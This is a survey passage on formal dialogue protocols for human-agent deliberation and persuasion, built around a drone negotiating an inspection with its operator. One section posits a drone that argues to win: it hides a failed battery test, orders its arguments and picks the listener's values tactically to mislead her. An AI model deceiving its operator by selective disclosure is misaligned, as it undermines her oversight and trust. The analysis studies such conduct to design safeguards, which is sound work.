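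Blaylock, Dowding and Allen (2002) point out that talking to a planning program involves much more than adding and removing goals. Allen and Ferguson (2002) describe a prototype in which a user and the system together build plans to evacuate a fictitious island. *A Collaborative Problem-Solving Model of Dialogue* (Blaylock and Allen, 2005) gives the formal version, which also covers conversations in which the partners alternate between planning and acting, so they can return to an objective after work on it has begun. A model of this kind describes what each speaker is trying to change, whereas argumentation researchers concentrated on when a party has to give a reason and what happens if it can't.

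### The eight stages of deliberation

The framework of Hitchcock and colleagues, which later researchers often call the McBurney, Hitchcock and Parsons model, divides a deliberation into eight stages.

| Stage | What the participants do | Main locutions |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Raise a governing question about what to do | open, enter |
| Inform | Discuss the question, goals, constraints, facts, and perspectives such as cost or risk | propose, assert, retract, ask to justify |
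| Propose | Suggest possible actions | propose |
| Consider | Comment on the suggestions from different perspectives | assert, prefer, ask to justify |
| Revise | Change the question, goals, constraints, perspectives or actions in light of the comments | propose |
| Recommend | Put one action to the group | move, assert |
| Confirm | Accept the action a second time, so that it becomes the group's decision | assert |
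| Close | Leave the dialogue | withdraw |

Participants can move between the stages as often as they like, within a few limits. An Inform stage must come before any proposal, and someone must make a proposal before anyone can consider, revise or recommend one. Confirm can only follow Recommend, and the dialogue must close once everyone has confirmed.

The locutions differ in how far they commit the speaker. Proposing something adds nothing to the speaker's commitment store. Asserting it adds an entry that everyone can see, and retracting it deletes that entry. A participant can state a preference between two actions only after someone has evaluated both, so that the others can contest the grounds for it. If one participant asks another to justify an assertion, the other must retract it or defend it in a persuasion dialogue inside the deliberation. Hitchcock and colleagues leave the rules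 of that inner dialogue to other models.

The Revise stage draws on the philosopher Harald Wohlrapp's idea that people often answer an objection by changing the proposal. For example, if someone opposes a law permitting euthanasia because malicious relatives could abuse it, its supporters can add a requirement that the patient be of sound mind and have consented in advance. In the paper's example, three participants discuss the possible health risks of mobile phones. One proposes a ban on sales, which carries the lowest risk, but another objects that it would be expensive. The first then proposes a new option, limiting how much people use their phones. A third objects that this is impractical, and the first goes back to preferring a ban.

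Many designers let an agent say only what it can already support with an acceptable argument. Hitchcock and colleagues reject this condition for deliberation, because there may be no participant who can make the case for the best option alone. They note that real deliberations often benefit from whimsical or apparently random suggestions. Their rules allow new options but don't explain how to find them. An agent needs a mechanism for proposing options, which they leave the designer to build. Other researchers have described agents that use argument at every step as they choose an overall goal together, break it down into subgoals and form a plan.

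Hitchcock and colleagues contrast their model with TRAINS, a computer assistant for scheduling rail freight. In TRAINS, the user's goal is paramount, and the system helps find a plan to achieve it. In their own model, the participants are equals and must all agree to a decision. Between a person and an agent, this unanimity rule lets each veto the other's goals.

### The drone and its operator settle on a shorter pass

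Under the eight-stage rules, the drone and its operator might discuss the inspection as follows.

| Stage | Move | Added to the drone's store | Added to the operator's store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 1. The drone opens a dialogue on how to use the remaining flight time | – | – |
| Open | 2. The operator enters | – | – |
| Inform | 3. The drone asserts a fact: there is heat in the building | Heat | – |
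| Inform | 4. The drone asserts a goal: keep people safe | Safety | – |
| Inform | 5. The operator asserts a goal: finish the 30-minute map | – | Map |
| Inform | 6. The drone asserts a constraint: the battery lasts 40 minutes | 40-minute limit | – |
| Propose | 7. The drone proposes a 15-minute inspection | – | – |
| Consider | 8. The operator asserts an evaluation: 30 + 15 = 45, which exceeds 40 | – | Inspection too long |
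| Revise | 9. The drone proposes an 8-minute pass over the roof | – | – |
| Consider | 10. The drone asserts an evaluation: 30 + 8 = 38, which is within 40 | Pass fits | – |
| Consider | 11. The drone asserts an evaluation: the pass would reveal a serious fire | Pass serves safety | – |
| Consider | 12. The operator asks it to justify move 11 | – | – |
| Recommend | 13. The drone moves that they decide on the pass | 8-minute pass | – |
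| Recommend | 14. The operator asserts the pass | – | 8-minute pass |
| Confirm | 15. Both assert the pass again | Already there | Already there |
| Close | 16. The operator withdraws, which ends the dialogue | – | – |

After move 12, the drone has to retract its claim or defend it. Suppose it explains that a serious fire would warm the roof and that its thermal camera can measure this from above, and the operator is satisfied. If it had no such reason, it would have to retract the claim, and she would have little cause to agree to the pass.

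(In the terms of Hitchcock and colleagues, the inspection and the pass are actions, because they use "goal" for a state of the world such as people being safe. The pass still counts as a revised goal, because both parties accept it in place of the first proposal.)

The drone never has to retract the 15-minute inspection, because proposing it added nothing to the drone's commitment store. By the end, the only entry the two stores share is the 8-minute pass. The operator has not committed to the view that the heat is dangerous, and the drone has not committed to the importance of the map.

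The goal was revised mainly because of her objection at move 8. The drone had information on how long the battery would last and could have added up the times itself, but no rule required it to. If she had missed the problem, she could have confirmed the longer inspection and lost part of her map. The protocol also doesn't specify how much evidence a participant needs before asserting or accepting something. Other models regulate this with "assertion attitudes" and "acceptance attitudes".

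She does have some protection at move 14. A participant who disagrees with a recommendation, or would rather not take a position, can say nothing. The group then has no decision, so the drone cannot treat her silence as consent.

### Selecting from the proposals

*A Formal Argumentation Framework for Deliberation Dialogues*, by Kok, Meyer and colleagues, connects the arguments for and against a proposal to its chances, which Hitchcock and colleagues don't do. In this framework, the agents agree on a common goal before the dialogue starts, and any argument for a proposal must show how the proposal would achieve that goal.

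Each proposal begins a tree of replies, and every reply either attacks or surrenders to an earlier move. A move is "in" if every participant has surrendered to it, or if none of the attacks on it is in. Otherwise it is "out". To keep the discussion on topic, an attack must change whether the proposal is in or out. A looser version also permits attacks that add or remove a way for the proposal to be in.

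In their example, three agents are looking for a restaurant where they will all enjoy the food.

- **The pizzeria.** The first agent proposes it because the pizza is tasty. The second says the toppings are dull, and when the third asks why, adds that the menu never changes. Nobody answers this, so the pizzeria is out.
- **The bistro.** The second agent proposes it for its steaks, and the third supports it for its seafood. The first objects that steak is no longer on the menu. That defeats the argument about steaks, but the seafood keeps the bistro in.
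- **The pub.** The second agent suggests it late in the conversation. The first rejects it without giving a reason, and nobody asks for one, so the pub is out.

Kok and colleagues call a proposal justifiable if it is in, invalid if its proposer has dropped it, and defensible otherwise. The bistro is therefore justifiable, while the pizzeria and the pub are only defensible. Justifiable proposals rank highest by default, but the agents' preferences also matter, and the first agent still prefers the pizzeria. The designer chooses how the final decision is made, which could be by a vote, a formula for combining preferences or an agent with the authority to decide.

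The agents can add proposals during the dialogue, as the second agent did with the pub, but each proposal starts a separate tree. The 8-minute pass would therefore appear as a competing proposal to the 15-minute inspection, and the dialogue's structure would not show that it answered the operator's objection. The framework works well for identifying which proposals have survived criticism, but it has no step for using that criticism to improve a proposal.

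### Agreeing for different reasons

People can often agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Black and Atkinson, in *Agreeing what to do*, designed a two-agent dialogue that makes use of this. The opening move fixes a goal, and the agents look for an action to achieve it. Each argument names an action, the goal, a value such as cost or enjoyment, and whether the action promotes or demotes that value. Each agent has its own private ranking of the values.

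An argument against an action attacks every argument for it, and arguments for different actions attack one another. Even two arguments for the same action conflict if they are based on different values, since an agent may accept the action for one reason but not for another. Whether an attack succeeds for a given agent depends on how that agent ranks the values involved. An agent finds an action agreeable if at least one argument for it survives.

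Each agent's strategy is to agree to an action if it can. Otherwise it argues for an action it finds agreeable, and if it can't do that, it argues against a proposed action it doesn't find agreeable. If it can do none of these, it moves to close the dialogue.

In the example, both agents want to go out for dinner. The first cares most about a short journey, and the second cares most about cost. The second suggests a Chinese restaurant because it is cheap, and the first replies that an Italian restaurant is cheap too. The second accepts the Italian restaurant because it is cheap, and the first accepts it because it is nearby. Neither agent has to learn the other's ranking or give up its own to reach agreement.

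Black and Atkinson prove that every such dialogue ends, that the agents agree only on actions both find agreeable, and that they will agree if such an action exists when the dialogue ends. An agent can still lose a possible agreement by choosing the wrong argument.

They show this with an action *a* and four values, which the two agents rank as follows, from most to least important:

Agent 1: v3, v1, v4, v2
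Agent 2: v2, v1, v4, v3

Agent 2 can argue that *a* promotes v3 or that it promotes v4, and it happens to choose v4. Agent 1 has an argument that *a* demotes v1, which it ranks above v4, so it objects. Agent 2 also ranks v1 above both v3 and v4, so the objection changes its mind and the negotiation fails. If Agent 2 had mentioned v3, which Agent 1 cares about most, they would have agreed on *a*.

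As a remedy, Black and Atkinson propose an opponent model, which would let an agent infer the other side's values from what that side says and refuses. This should help two cooperative agents find agreements they would otherwise miss. The model would also let an agent identify the reason most likely to persuade a person, whether or not that was the agent's own reason for the proposal.

If each agent has one action to offer and ranks the value behind its own action highest, no argument will persuade either to accept the other's. For these cases, Black and Atkinson planned another dialogue in which the agents could compromise over the values themselves, for example by each swapping its top two. That might be harmless between programs, but a person who agreed to it would be changing what she cares about to reach an agreement.

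### Going up to a purpose and down to another goal

When two goals conflict, the parties can look at what each goal is for, as in interest-based negotiation. *Formal reconciliatory dialogue based on shift from forward to backward deliberation* turns this approach into a protocol, using a dispute that Robert Kowalski and Francesca Toni described in 1994. A university department was setting up a committee on resources. The Director of Administration wanted only administrative officers on it, for efficiency, while the Director of Research wanted elected members as well, for democracy.

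It turned out that one director expected the committee to administer resources and the other expected it to make policy. They could therefore have a small committee of officers administer resources and leave policy to the existing committee of section heads, which represented the whole department.

The formal model reaches this result with two rules of inference. Writing Dx for "x is desirable", they are:

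Forward: Dα, γ, (β ∧ γ → α) ⇝ Dβ
Backward: Dα, γ, (α ∧ γ → β) ⇝ Dβ

Under the forward rule, if α is desirable and γ doing β would bring it about in the present circumstances, then β is also desirable as a means to α. Under the backward rule, if α is desirable and would bring about β, then β may be the purpose that makes α desirable.

The backward rule leads from the wish for a democratic resources committee to a possible reason for it. If that committee makes policy, being democratic will make the policy fair, so fairness may be the underlying desire. The forward rule then leads from that desire to other ways of getting a fair policy. The section heads could make it, since they represent the department's different views. The resources committee can then be small and efficient.

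In the dialogue, these steps appear in reverse. The first agent claims that the section heads should make policy. If a second agent asks why, the first answers that this would make the policy fair. If the second then asks why fairness is desirable, the first can switch to the backward rule and appeal to the wish for a democratic committee.

The backward rule can also treat a side effect as a purpose. In the same example, a democratic committee would make policy less effective, so the rule suggests that somebody wants ineffective policy. The model blocks this conclusion only because the wish for an efficient committee supports the opposite one. Similarly, the drone could reason that because finishing the map will run down its battery, the operator must want a flat battery. If nothing else in the dialogue counted against this conclusion, only her objection would block it.

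The paper proves that, once nobody has relevant questions or reasons left to add, a claim stands exactly when it is a reconciling desire according to the facts stated in the dialogue. In its worked example, the two agents pool their knowledge to find a new goal that neither could have derived alone. But the model doesn't let anyone dispute a stated fact, and it has no commitment stores, turn-taking or rules for ending the dialogue. A person negotiating with an agent would need all of these.

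For the drone, the protocol could lead from the inspection up to keeping people safe, and then down to the call to the caretaker.

### Questioning a planner's goal

Some protocols let a person question a plan without changing it. In *Argument Schemes and Dialogue for Explainable Planning*, Mahesar and Parsons (2021) let the user of a planning program ask four questions: whether the plan is a solution, whether an action is possible, whether a given state can come about, and whether the plan can achieve a goal. For each question, the planner has an argument scheme, a template for an argument that it fills in from its model of the problem.

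The example uses toy blocks, with A on B and B on C. The user asks whether the planner can take A off B. The planner answers that A is on B and has nothing on top of it, which is all the action requires. A joint commitment store records the questions and answers so that neither side repeats itself.

The drone's operator could use the question about goals to ask whether the plan will produce a finished map. If the drone's model includes the battery, the drone can't construct an argument that the plan will do so, so the dialogue ends with the plan judged invalid. The protocol offers no way to fix the problem.

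The user also can't ask whether a goal is worth having, or tell the planner something it doesn't know. Mahesar and Parsons assume a rational user who believes only the facts in the planner's model, which excludes an operator who knows that the building is a bakery. If the user stops asking questions, the system records the explanation as acceptable, so someone who stopped because she was tired or confused would count as satisfied. Under the eight-stage rules, her silence would instead prevent a decision.

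### Which rules can create a goal

The protocols differ in what they fix before the conversation begins, and this largely determines whether the parties can arrive at a goal that neither started with.

| Protocol | Settled in advance | Can it produce a goal that neither party brought? |
|---|---|---|
| Chu-Carroll and Carberry | The user's goal | No, only a revised plan and revised beliefs |
| Rochester model | No particular objective | Yes, if the partners think of one and adopt it |
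| Hitchcock and colleagues | A governing question, which the participants can revise | Yes, in the Revise stage |
| Kok and colleagues | The common goal | A new way to reach it, if someone adds it as a separate proposal |
| Black and Atkinson | The goal, and the actions each agent knows | No, they select an action that at least one of them knew |
| Reconciliatory dialogue | The desires in conflict | Yes, by combining what the parties know |
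| Mahesar and Parsons | The plan and its goals | No, the user can only question them |

Of these, only the reconciliatory model includes a method for finding the new goal. The other models that allow a new goal leave the parties to think of it themselves. In the drone's dialogue, the operator found the problem and the drone came up with the solution, which is likely to happen whenever the agent knows more about what is feasible. The operator can reject an 8-minute pass but may never learn that a 5-minute one is possible.

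### When the facts change or time runs out

The facts may change during a conversation about what to do. Walton, Toniolo and Norman, in *Towards a Richer Model of Deliberation Dialogue*, consider the eight-stage framework the leading model of deliberation in artificial intelligence, but find that it doesn't handle such changes well because participants can add facts to their commitment stores only in the Inform stage.

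Their example is a man called Brian, whose scanner leaves a black line down the middle of every page. He follows the steps in a troubleshooting guide, but the line is still there. An agent acting for him would have to record that the steps had failed, or it would keep recommending them. The criticism may be slightly too strong, since the rules of Hitchcock and colleagues let participants return to the Inform stage at any time. But those rules don't require participants to consider new facts when they choose their next proposal.

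Walton and colleagues object more strongly to later protocols, including that of Kok and colleagues, in which the agents receive their options at the start and don't use what they learn to look for new ones. They propose a locution called "disclose" that lets a participant volunteer a new fact at any point. The others add the fact to what they know and can change their plans accordingly.

In one example, set after a disaster, a local authority wants to shut off a water supply, but an aid organisation needs the water for a field hospital on the same site. The authority explains that the water is contaminated, and that nobody may run a hospital there because excavators are at work. The aid organisation accepts the shutdown and decides to build its hospital somewhere else.

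A test of the effect of disclosure used 275 generated pairs of plans for such agents, with about 50 actions in each plan. With disclosure, the agents resolved a median of 48% of the conflicts between their plans, compared with 30% without it. They also gave up fewer goals, dropping a goal to remove a median of 24% of conflicts instead of 43%. The agents were all programs, which can take in every disclosed fact and replan at once, but a person may not be able to do that.

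If new facts can always reopen a question, the participants need some way to stop. Walton and colleagues list ten criteria for a successful deliberation, including whether the participants considered all the proposals they should have, whether their information was accurate and complete, and whether dominant personalities had too much influence. A deliberation that ends without a decision would presumably be a failure under the eight-stage model, but it can still do well on these criteria because the participants may have learned what is wrong with their proposals.

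The participants are supposed to agree that they have met the criteria before they close the dialogue. But Walton and colleagues have not implemented the criteria in a program, and their simulations include rough measures of only two, the quality of the information and the thoroughness of the discussion.

In *Missing Phases of Deliberation Dialogue for Real Applications*, Walton, Toniolo and Norman (2014) suggest a majority vote if time runs out, and they let the participants reopen the dialogue if the solution doesn't work. When one person and one agent disagree, a vote would end in a tie, so somebody has to decide beforehand whose view prevails or what the agent will do if there is no agreement.

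The drone and its operator could easily run into this problem. Their plan takes 38 of the 40 minutes, so if the drone is in the air during the discussion, they have two minutes to talk. After three minutes, the battery has 37 minutes left and the 8-minute pass no longer fits. If the drone discloses this before they confirm, they can shorten the pass to 7 minutes. If they have already confirmed, the eight-stage rules require them to close the dialogue and start a new one, which uses more battery.

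## What the formal rules do about an agent that argues to win

In the last example, the drone told its operator that the 8-minute pass no longer fitted, although this counted against its own proposal. A locution such as "disclose" allows an agent to volunteer such a fact but doesn't oblige it to. Suppose instead that its designers built the drone to get its proposals adopted, and that it is arguing for the original 15-minute inspection.

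- A: The drone proposes to inspect the building because there is heat inside.
- B: The operator objects that the map would go unfinished, because the battery won't last long enough for both tasks.
- C: The drone answers that there is a spare battery in the van.
- D: The spare failed its last test. Only the drone has the test record, and it doesn't bring it up.

D attacks C, C attacks B, and B attacks A. With F(S) again standing for everything acceptable with respect to S, Dung's rule gives:

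Without D: F(∅) = {C}, F({C}) = {A, C}
With D: F(∅) = {D}, F({D}) = {B, D}

The arguments the operator has heard justify the inspection, but the drone knows something that defeats them. If she agrees to the inspection and the spare fails, she loses part of her map, even though everything the drone told her was true.

### Reasons on demand

Persuasion protocols usually require a speaker to support its claims. *Properties and complexity of some formal inter-agent dialogues* (Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud, 2003) proves that agents in its system can always do so. In that system, an argument is a pair (S, p), where p is the claim and S is a minimal consistent set of beliefs from which p follows. An agent may assert p only if it has such a set, so it can answer any challenge to p with S.

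If the operator challenges C, the drone can therefore show her the list of equipment in the van. It has to give the evidence for its claim, but not the evidence against it.

She would do better to ask whether the spare battery works. In the paper's information-seeking protocol, an agent must answer yes or no if it can. But she will ask only if she already suspects the battery, and the persuasion protocol allows only claims, challenges and acceptances, not questions. A drone with evidence on both sides, including an older test that the battery passed, might also be able to choose its answer.

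The commitment store doesn't help her either. It would reveal a contradiction if the drone had called the spare sound and later admitted that the spare had failed, but the drone never called it sound. Each agent can also use what the other has put on record in its own arguments, so an agent that wants to win has a reason to say as little as possible.

The rules stop an agent from winning by persistence. In all three of the paper's protocols, including the one for inquiry, the dialogue ends as soon as an agent repeats itself, and the number of moves grows at most in proportion to the number of beliefs the agents hold. The persuader also carries the burden of proof. A listener who accepts only what survives all her objections stays unconvinced if her argument is exactly as strong as the persuader's.

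### Claims that the speaker would reject

Parsons and colleagues also restrict what an agent may assert by giving it one of three "assertion attitudes". Each agent ranks its beliefs, and an argument is only as strong as the weakest belief in its support. The table applies the attitudes to a bolder claim than C, assuming the drone trusts the test record.

| Attitude | The agent may assert a claim if | May the drone say that the spare will let them finish the map? |
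|---|---|---|
| Confident | It has any argument for the claim | Yes |
| Careful | It has an argument for the claim and no stronger one for the opposite | Yes, unless it has a stronger argument that the map will go unfinished |
| Thoughtful | It has an argument that survives every objection it knows of | No, because of the failed test |

The three "acceptance attitudes" apply the same tests to what an agent hears. A credulous agent accepts any claim that comes with an argument. A cautious agent does too, unless it has a stronger argument for the opposite. A skeptical agent accepts a claim only if the argument for it survives every objection the agent can construct.

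A confident speaker may be honest but never have looked for objections. Parsons and colleagues defend saying what seems right and checking it only if somebody objects, as a reasonable way to save effort. But when the listener is a person who doesn't know enough to object, nobody checks the claim.

In the paper, one agent misleads another if it convinces the other of something it would not itself accept. This definition covers hypocrisy more than harm, so a credulous agent can't mislead anyone, however bad its arguments, because it would have accepted them too. Parsons and colleagues set such agents aside and recommend either cautious agents that speak carefully or skeptical agents that speak thoughtfully. When two skeptical, thoughtful agents talk, one can convince the other of a claim only if both find it acceptable by the end of the dialogue.

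Another of their results implies that a skeptical agent can never mislead another skeptical agent, even if the speaker is merely confident in what it asserts. The drone seems to be a counterexample. Suppose it says that the spare will let them finish the map, although it knows of an objection that would stop it from accepting this claim from anybody else. The operator checks the claim against everything she knows, finds no objection and accepts it. The proof covers objections that the listener may have, but leaves out one that only the speaker has.

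Making the drone thoughtful would prevent that claim. But a thoughtful drone can still say that there is a spare battery in the van, which is true and survives every objection, and let the operator conclude that the map is safe. The attitudes apply to each assertion separately, regardless of what the listener will infer from it. Parsons and colleagues also acknowledge that their rules don't prevent an agent from lying if it has a strong enough reason to.

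### Rules that a listener can verify

More basically, the operator can't tell which of the attitudes the drone has. McBurney and Parsons, in *Desiderata for dialogue-game protocols for agent interactions*, list thirteen properties a good protocol should have. One of them, "externalization", requires designers to define a protocol only by behaviour that others can verify, not by participants' mental states. Their reason is that a clever enough agent can fake any mental state.

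The assertion attitudes don't meet this standard, since they depend on what an agent privately believes. McBurney and Parsons name two earlier models that also don't meet it, one of which Parsons helped design. Researchers disagree about which approach is better. According to Xydis and colleagues, some, including Walton and Krabbe, think a protocol should only keep the dialogue coherent, while Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud want it to refer to private beliefs so that agents are rational and honest.

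The two positions may be easier to combine when a person talks to a machine than when independent programs talk to each other. The drone's manufacturer, or an inspector with access to its stored beliefs, could check whether it speaks thoughtfully. The operator can't do this during the conversation, so she would have to rely on someone who had checked beforehand.

Several other desiderata would help her. She should know the rules before the dialogue starts, and the protocol should demand little reasoning from her. She should be able to change her preferences as she learns more and to retract earlier commitments, at least under some conditions. The 2003 protocols have no locution for retracting anything.

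McBurney and Parsons define a fair protocol as one that treats the participants equally or makes any differences explicit. A protocol can meet this definition even if the drone finds arguments much faster than she does. None of the thirteen properties requires a participant to reveal a fact that hurts its case. The transparency requirement covers only the rules and their consequences outside the dialogue, and another property is that participants should be able to pursue their own purposes, even conflicting ones.

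### When tactics decide the result

The same facts can lead to different conclusions depending on who says what and when. *On the Outcomes of Formal Inter-agent Dialogues* (Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud, 2003) studies how much this matters when the agents are thoughtful in what they assert and skeptical about what they hear.

They first show that even two such agents can agree on something that their combined knowledge would defeat. Their proof is abstract, but the drone example can illustrate it. Suppose the drone knows that the spare battery failed a test but doesn't know that the test matters. The operator knows that batteries that fail this test die within minutes, but she hasn't seen the test record. The drone says they can finish the map, and she accepts this. Both have checked the claim as strictly as they can, and neither is deliberately hiding anything.

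The order of the arguments can also change the result, whatever attitudes the agents have. An invented example follows the structure of their proof. The drone has two reasons for an inspection:

- The heat suggests that people are inside, and they may be in danger.
- The heat suggests that an empty building has caught fire, and nobody will raise the alarm.

The operator already believes that there are people inside, and she knows that a building can't be both occupied and empty. All these beliefs are equally strong. If the drone mentions the people first, she accepts the inspection. If it first says that the building is empty, she has a reason to doubt that anyone is inside, but her own belief gives her a reason to doubt that the building is empty. She then accepts neither argument, and she still refuses the inspection if the drone mentions the people afterwards. A drone that can predict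 this will choose the order that gets her to accept, and she will never know that the other order would have led her to refuse.

These results show that tactics matter, and Parsons and colleagues say that whether this is good depends on the context. A designer may want agents with some rhetorical skill, in which case tactics should matter. Or a designer may want a dialogue to work like a well-designed auction, in which the result depends on what the bidders think the item is worth and not on the order of their bids.

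The paper gives a condition for designers who want to rule out tactics. The order of assertions makes no difference if and only if the agents accept exactly the claims that are acceptable given everything the two of them know together. (The proof of the "only if" half assumes that some permitted sequence of moves would bring out the missing argument.) To guarantee that the condition holds, the agents must assert everything relevant to the question, including the failed test.

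It is hard to tell in advance which facts are relevant, since a connection may emerge at any point. To be safe, the agents could assert everything they know, but Parsons and colleagues think this would take too many messages and too much computation, and they hope to find a better definition of relevance. Asserting everything would be worse for a person. The operator had two minutes to discuss the 8-minute pass, and she could easily miss one failed test in a long list of true statements.

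### Choosing reasons to suit the listener

An agent can also gain an advantage by knowing what persuades its listener. In *Choosing persuasive arguments for action*, Black and Atkinson built the kind of opponent model they had proposed for their two-agent dialogue. For each value, the agent estimates the probability that an argument based on that value will persuade the other agent. It uses the argument with the highest estimate, and lowers that estimate if the other agent doesn't agree.

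In their example, two agents are planning a Saturday together. The first cares most about company, then distance, then variety, and least about money. The second ranks these in reverse. The first agent suggests a restaurant for the sake of company, but the second objects that it is too far away. The first then suggests a picnic because it is nearby, but the second wants more variety. When the first points out that a picnic is cheap, the second agrees.

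The first agent therefore succeeded with the reason that matters least to it. The picnic is cheap, so the argument would satisfy any of the assertion attitudes, which require a claim to have support but not to be the speaker's own reason for the proposal.

This can help both sides. Suppose some action would be agreeable to both agents if they pooled all their arguments. Black and Atkinson prove that if one agent finds that action agreeable at some point in the dialogue, and knows exactly which value would persuade the other, the dialogue ends in agreement.

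But the agents may agree on a different action. In another of their examples, the agents agree on an action that neither would have accepted if they had heard all the arguments. Suppose the drone and its operator can either inspect the building, which is quicker, or call the caretaker, which is more discreet, and both care more about speed than discretion. The drone knows that the inspection is expensive, but cost matters least to it and most to the operator. The operator knows that the flight passes close to power lines, but damage to the drone matters least to her and most to the drone. They agree on the inspection because neither mentions the objection that would have changed the other's mind. If they had mentioned both, they would have called the caretaker. This can happen even under Black and Atkinson's assumption that agents never mislead each other.

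Black and Hunter (2015), in *Reasons and Options for Updating an Opponent Model in Persuasion Dialogues*, asked when such a model is worth having. Their persuader makes its assertions in a fixed order and uses the model only to decide when to give up. The model is a list of the sets of beliefs that the listener might hold. They compare three versions:

- The exhaustive persuader ignores the model and continues until it has nothing left to say.
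- The basic persuader adds whatever it has told the listener to each set on the list, and gives up when nothing it could still say would work on any of them.
- The smart persuader does the same, but also crosses out any set that would already have convinced the listener.

If the listener's real beliefs are on the list at the start, all three persuaders succeed in exactly the same cases. The model only saves time, because the basic and smart persuaders can recognise sooner that they cannot succeed. If her real beliefs aren't on the list, the model can make the persuader fail.

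In one of their cases, the listener believes *a* and *b*, and adding *e* would convince her. The persuader thinks she believes either *b* and *e*, or *b* and *d*, or only *c*. It asserts *a*, and she isn't convinced. The smart persuader reasons that *a* would have convinced her if she had held either of the first two sets, so it concludes that she believed only *c*. Nothing it has left to assert would convince someone who believes *a* and *c*, so it gives up. The other two persuaders go on to assert *e* and win.

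A mistaken model therefore protects the listener here, and an accurate one lets the persuader do no more harm than a patient persuader could do without it. This is limited reassurance, because the persuader, unlike the agent in the picnic example, isn't allowed to use its model to choose what to say. The listener also believes everything she hears and can only say whether she is convinced yet, so the results don't cover someone who argues back.

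### Making disclosure the best strategy

A designer could also try to ensure that an agent gains nothing by hiding an argument. *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation* (Rahwan and Larson, 2008) applies mechanism design to this problem, the branch of game theory that economists use to design auctions and voting rules. It treats a debate as a game in which all agents simultaneously reveal whichever of their arguments they choose, and a fixed rule such as Dung's determines which of those are accepted. The rule is strategy-proof if each agent does at least as well by revealing all its arguments as by any other strategy, whatever the other agents do.

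In the first model, every agent wants as many of its own arguments accepted as possible. Full disclosure is then the best strategy only under certain restrictions on which arguments attack which.

A persuader usually cares about one conclusion and uses its other arguments to support that conclusion. In *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé therefore gave each agent a single "focal" argument that it wants accepted. Their main example, a chain of four arguments with the same shape as the drone's, shows that Dung's rule is not strategy-proof in general. One agent holds the arguments at both ends of the chain, and it loses if it reveals both but wins if it withholds the one that corresponds to D.

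The mechanism is provably strategy-proof exactly when no agent could rescue a losing focal argument by withholding arguments. This condition is difficult to check directly, but a simpler one is sufficient. If no agent holds an argument against its own case, they all do best by revealing everything. An argument counts against an agent's own case if a chain of attacks leads from it to the agent's focal argument in an odd number of steps.

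D leads to A in three steps (D attacks C, C attacks B, B attacks A), so the drone has a reason to hide D. C leads to A in two steps and so defends it. This suggests that a practical remedy is to give the test records to a separate program whose only aim is to get its fault reports accepted. The drone would then hold only A and C, the new program would hold D, and neither would have a reason to hide an argument.

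The simpler condition isn't always necessary. Suppose the drone could also say that a colleague will finish the map tomorrow, and nobody could dispute this. The inspection would survive the operator's objection even if the drone revealed the failed test, so the drone would gain nothing by hiding it.

For these results, Rahwan and colleagues assume that an outside verifier can check whether an agent has the arguments it presents. An agent caught inventing one is thrown out, much as a court may disregard all the evidence of a witness who commits perjury. Because the verifier deals with invented arguments, the theorems deal with withheld ones. The paper also analyses the case where agents can invent arguments without being caught. In *Argumentation Mechanism Design for Preferred Semantics*, Pan, Larson and Rahwan ask when honesty is the best strategy under one of Dung's bolder rules for accepting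 arguments.

In a conversation between two parties, it isn't obvious who would be the verifier. The operator has no independent access to the drone's records, which is why she was relying on the drone.

### What the listener has to work out

These theorems also assume a judge that applies Dung's rule without mistakes. A skeptical listener has a similar task, which Parsons and colleagues show can be difficult. In their system, deciding whether a set of beliefs contains an argument for some claim is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Roughly, it would probably stay hard even for a computer that could solve in one step any problem in NP, a class that includes many hard problems. Checking whether the argument survives all objections is harder still.

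These are worst-case results for one logic, and Parsons and colleagues expect simpler languages to make the task easier. But even in their system, it takes less computation to be credulous than skeptical, and less to speak confidently than thoughtfully, so a listener who wants to protect herself has to do more work than a speaker who doesn't mind misleading her.

Their model also leaves out persuasion that provides no new information. In their example, which the model can represent, someone comes to think that Henry Kissinger is a bad man after reading evidence about his part in prolonging the Vietnam war. But suppose someone already knew the evidence, thought that Kissinger's work as a statesman outweighed it, and changed their mind when asked to imagine that one of the dead was their own child. The model can't represent this change because both agents share a fixed ranking of beliefs. Parsons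 and colleagues mention another system that could handle this second case.

A drone that spoke to the operator in ordinary language could make the same kind of appeal by asking her to imagine her own child in the building. She would have nothing to challenge, because the appeal doesn't assert anything. A program that kept to the 2003 protocols couldn't make this appeal, because they have no locution for it.

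## Simulations of agents that argue about what to do

The theorems about dialogue games establish what can happen when two agents argue, but not how often it happens. To find out, researchers have made programs argue with each other, in some studies millions of times. These simulations can show when arguing helps, as long as their assumptions hold, but not how people understand an argument, tire of it, defer to it or resist it, because a simulated agent does only what its designer built it to do. Researchers also define success differently, with some counting any agreement and others only a good one.

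### Furnishing a house from memory

People often give reasons that their listener already knows. Someone walking to work might suggest taking Walnut Street and add that it's shorter, although her companion knows this. Walker (1995), in *The Effect of Resource Limits and Task Complexity on Collaborative Planning in Dialogue*, studied 55 conversations from a radio programme on personal finance and found that about 12% of the utterances were similarly redundant. She suspected that these reminders help listeners who can't keep everything they know in mind at once.

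To test this, she built Design-World, in which two agents furnish a two-room house with four items in each room. Each agent owns 12 items worth between 10 and 56 points, and both know all the values from the start. They take turns proposing an item for a room, and the listener either accepts or proposes an item it rates higher. In one version the agents only make proposals, while in another they also state the item's value each time as a reason to accept it.

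An agent can use only the facts it finds within a certain distance of its current position in memory, where recent and often-repeated facts are easier to find. Walker compared agents with short, medium and long search distances and ran 200 conversations at each distance for each strategy.

In Design-World, the agents' score is the total value of the furniture they place, minus points for every message, inference and memory search by either agent. A full house takes at least eight proposals, so if each message loses 10 points, giving a reason with every proposal loses at least 80. One complete plan in the paper is worth 434 points.

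The table compares agents that stated their reasons with agents that didn't.

| Conditions | Little memory | Medium memory | Large memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking, thinking and remembering are free | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| Searching memory is the main cost | No difference | Better | Slightly better, but not significantly |
| Each message costs 10 points | Worse | No difference | Worse |
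| The agents must share their reasons, and everything is free | Better | Better | Better |
| The agents must share their reasons, and each message costs 10 points | Better | Better | Worse |

Contrary to Walker's expectation, reasons didn't help the most forgetful agents in the basic task, because a reminder takes up room in memory. An agent that has just heard what a rug is worth may forget that it owns a lamp. In a shorter first report, *Discourse and Deliberation*, Walker (1994) found that reasons lowered the scores of forgetful agents when agents lost no points for searching memory and only 1 point for each message.

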